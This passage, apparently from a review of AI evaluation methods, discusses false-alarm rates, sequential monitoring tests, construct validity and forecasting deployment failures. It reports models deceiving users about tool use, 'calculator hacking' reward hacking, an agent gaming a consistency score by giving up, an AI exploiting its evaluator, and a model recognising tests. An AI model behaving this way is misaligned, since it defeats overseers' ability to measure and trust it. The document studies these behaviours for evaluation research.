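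Catching all 20 faulty updates would raise the share of real alarms only slightly, to 29%. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Repeating the battery after each alarm also helps if the errors in the two runs are independent. The second run would again flag about 16 of the 18 faulty updates but only two or three of the 49 sound ones, so about 87% of the double alarms would be real. But if a bad question or a change of server caused a wrong flag, the second run will probably repeat it.

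A buyer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate, and small studies measure it poorly. Kaplan's three false alarms in 120 comparisons are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%, even if the comparisons were independent. Across that range, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, between about 20% and 78% of alarms would be real.

### Checking again and again

Regular monitoring makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week on an unchanged model, collecting new answers each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

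The risk of a false alarm grows if the tester keeps adding answers to a single test and checks the result after each one. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the tester decides in advance how many answers to collect. The p-value fluctuates as answers accumulate, and it can fall below the threshold by chance. Zhou and colleagues note that with unlimited checking, a false alarm is certain.

Sequential tests stay valid however often the tester checks the results. Zhou and colleagues build theirs as a series of bets against the model. Suppose a model should get at least 90% of answers right, and the tester suspects it gets only 80%. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.2 / 0.1, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

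If the model really is 90% accurate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, which is 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A tester who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole series, however many times they check. Five wrong answers in a row at the start would be enough to raise it, because they bring the stake to 32. If the model's accuracy is 80%, the alarm takes about 70 answers on average, and at 60% it takes about 15.

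This simple version is slow to detect a change that comes late. If the model begins at 95% accuracy, the stake will typically have shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size after 100 answers. If accuracy then falls to 80%, the tester will need about 240 more answers instead of 70. Some of Zhou and colleagues' tests avoid this by dividing the stake among bets that begin at different times. The most powerful of the adaptive tests in their experiments also adjusted the bets to how often the model seemed to fail.

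They also tried the method on a real system that extracts facts about topics such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The team set a minimum of 83% for any group that made up at least 5% of cases. The auditing program learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which a fixed plan based on the overall average would have missed.

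*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes how such tests could monitor a deployed model, but reports no experiment. The main choice is between fewer false alarms and faster detection. In the betting example, raising the threshold from 20 to 100 lowers the chance of a false alarm to 1% but lengthens the wait at 80% accuracy from about 70 answers to about 100. Xie also warns against treating conversations in a live service as independent, because users adapt their questions to earlier answers.

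### Measuring the named property

A score can be repeatable and still be labelled as something it doesn't measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a company can measure something consistently and report it accurately without capturing the capability people want to compare.

One check is to give the same models two tests of the same property and see whether the results agree. In Aribandi and colleagues' results on religious stereotypes, they did not. The smaller BERT models scored 68.9% on CrowS-Pairs, a strong preference for the stereotype, but 51.8% on StereoSet, which is almost neutral. Either one of the tests is wrong or they measure different things under the same name. Contreras's questionnaire failed a similar check, since people's ratings of the models hardly matched the models' descriptions of themselves.

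A stronger check is to deliberately change the property being measured. To test a measure of reactivity, for example, researchers could train some copies of a model to change their advice when a question is reworded, and others to change only the length of their answers. A valid score should rise for the first group but not the second. Jeong's published reactivity scores would probably fail this check, because they equal the average change in answer length. Researchers could also check a score by repairing the model, if they compare the repair with a placebo.

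A score can also reflect the system around a model as well as the model itself. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum but left another model's score unchanged. Testers should therefore report results for the whole system they tested, as Hardy and colleagues also recommend when a company is choosing a system to deploy.

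### Predicting failures in use

No published study appears to have compared scores from any of these batteries with failures recorded in deployment. Success on other tests cannot replace this comparison. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and some error-prone models have scored similarly to more reliable ones.

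In the closest study, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, the same judge counted them in real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at those later counts.

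Across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On this content, the usual tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation was right 92% of the time. These two percentages could come from as few as 13 comparisons, but they are a reason for caution about any battery made of hard cases, which can show that a model is able to fail without showing whether it will fail more often than the previous model.

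The simulation predicted exact rates of misbehaviour about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91, but much of that is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others.

Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. It attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and live services. Using the same judge for both counts is another weakness, because a mistake the judge makes every time would look like a successful prediction.

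Zhang and Esposito compared their scores with evidence from outside the evaluation. While the interview agent's corrected scores rose, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two unrelated trends over a few months have an even chance of agreeing. Users may also have become less inclined to complain.

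The same study suggests that scores go out of date quickly. The agent's reliability changed even between recorded updates, and after about five weeks the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest difference the researchers saw after an update. The estimate is imprecise, but it means that a researcher who tested an agent once and then counted its failures for a year would mostly be studying an outdated score.

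A convincing study would follow many agents or many versions of one. Researchers would record the battery's scores before each release and then count failures per task or per tool call. The scores would have to predict those failures better than plain accuracy or the previous version's failure rate does. Pan and colleagues say that the necessary records are missing because no field repository stores agents' failures along with how much, and under what conditions, people used the agents. Existing incident registries help people find similar cases but cannot provide failure rates. Outsiders could start with public data, since Williams and colleagues found that simulations based on a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions.

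### Training to the test

A battery that meets all four demands can stop working once developers aim for a high score. Brookings's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* warns that benchmark tasks can accidentally end up in training data. Developers may also train for the score deliberately. Princeton's *Key Findings* page encourages developers to target each dimension of reliability, and cites gains in calibration and safety as evidence that this works.

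Scores could then rise faster than reliability. For example, a developer could raise an agent's outcome consistency score by making it give up immediately on tasks it sometimes solves, because failing five times out of five counts as perfect consistency. Pan and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which a self-modifying AI system raises its score by exploiting the evaluator.

The Princeton group recommends changing tests between uses by renaming data fields, reordering responses and injecting faults. This makes memorised answers less useful, although a developer can still train on the same kinds of variation. Testers can check whether a model has learned the test by comparing its results on published questions and secret ones of equal difficulty. If it has, it should do better on the published ones. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its provider,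 so each use makes the secret questions less secret.

Secrecy also does not stop a model from recognising that it is in a test and behaving differently. In the UK AI Security Institute report *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting.
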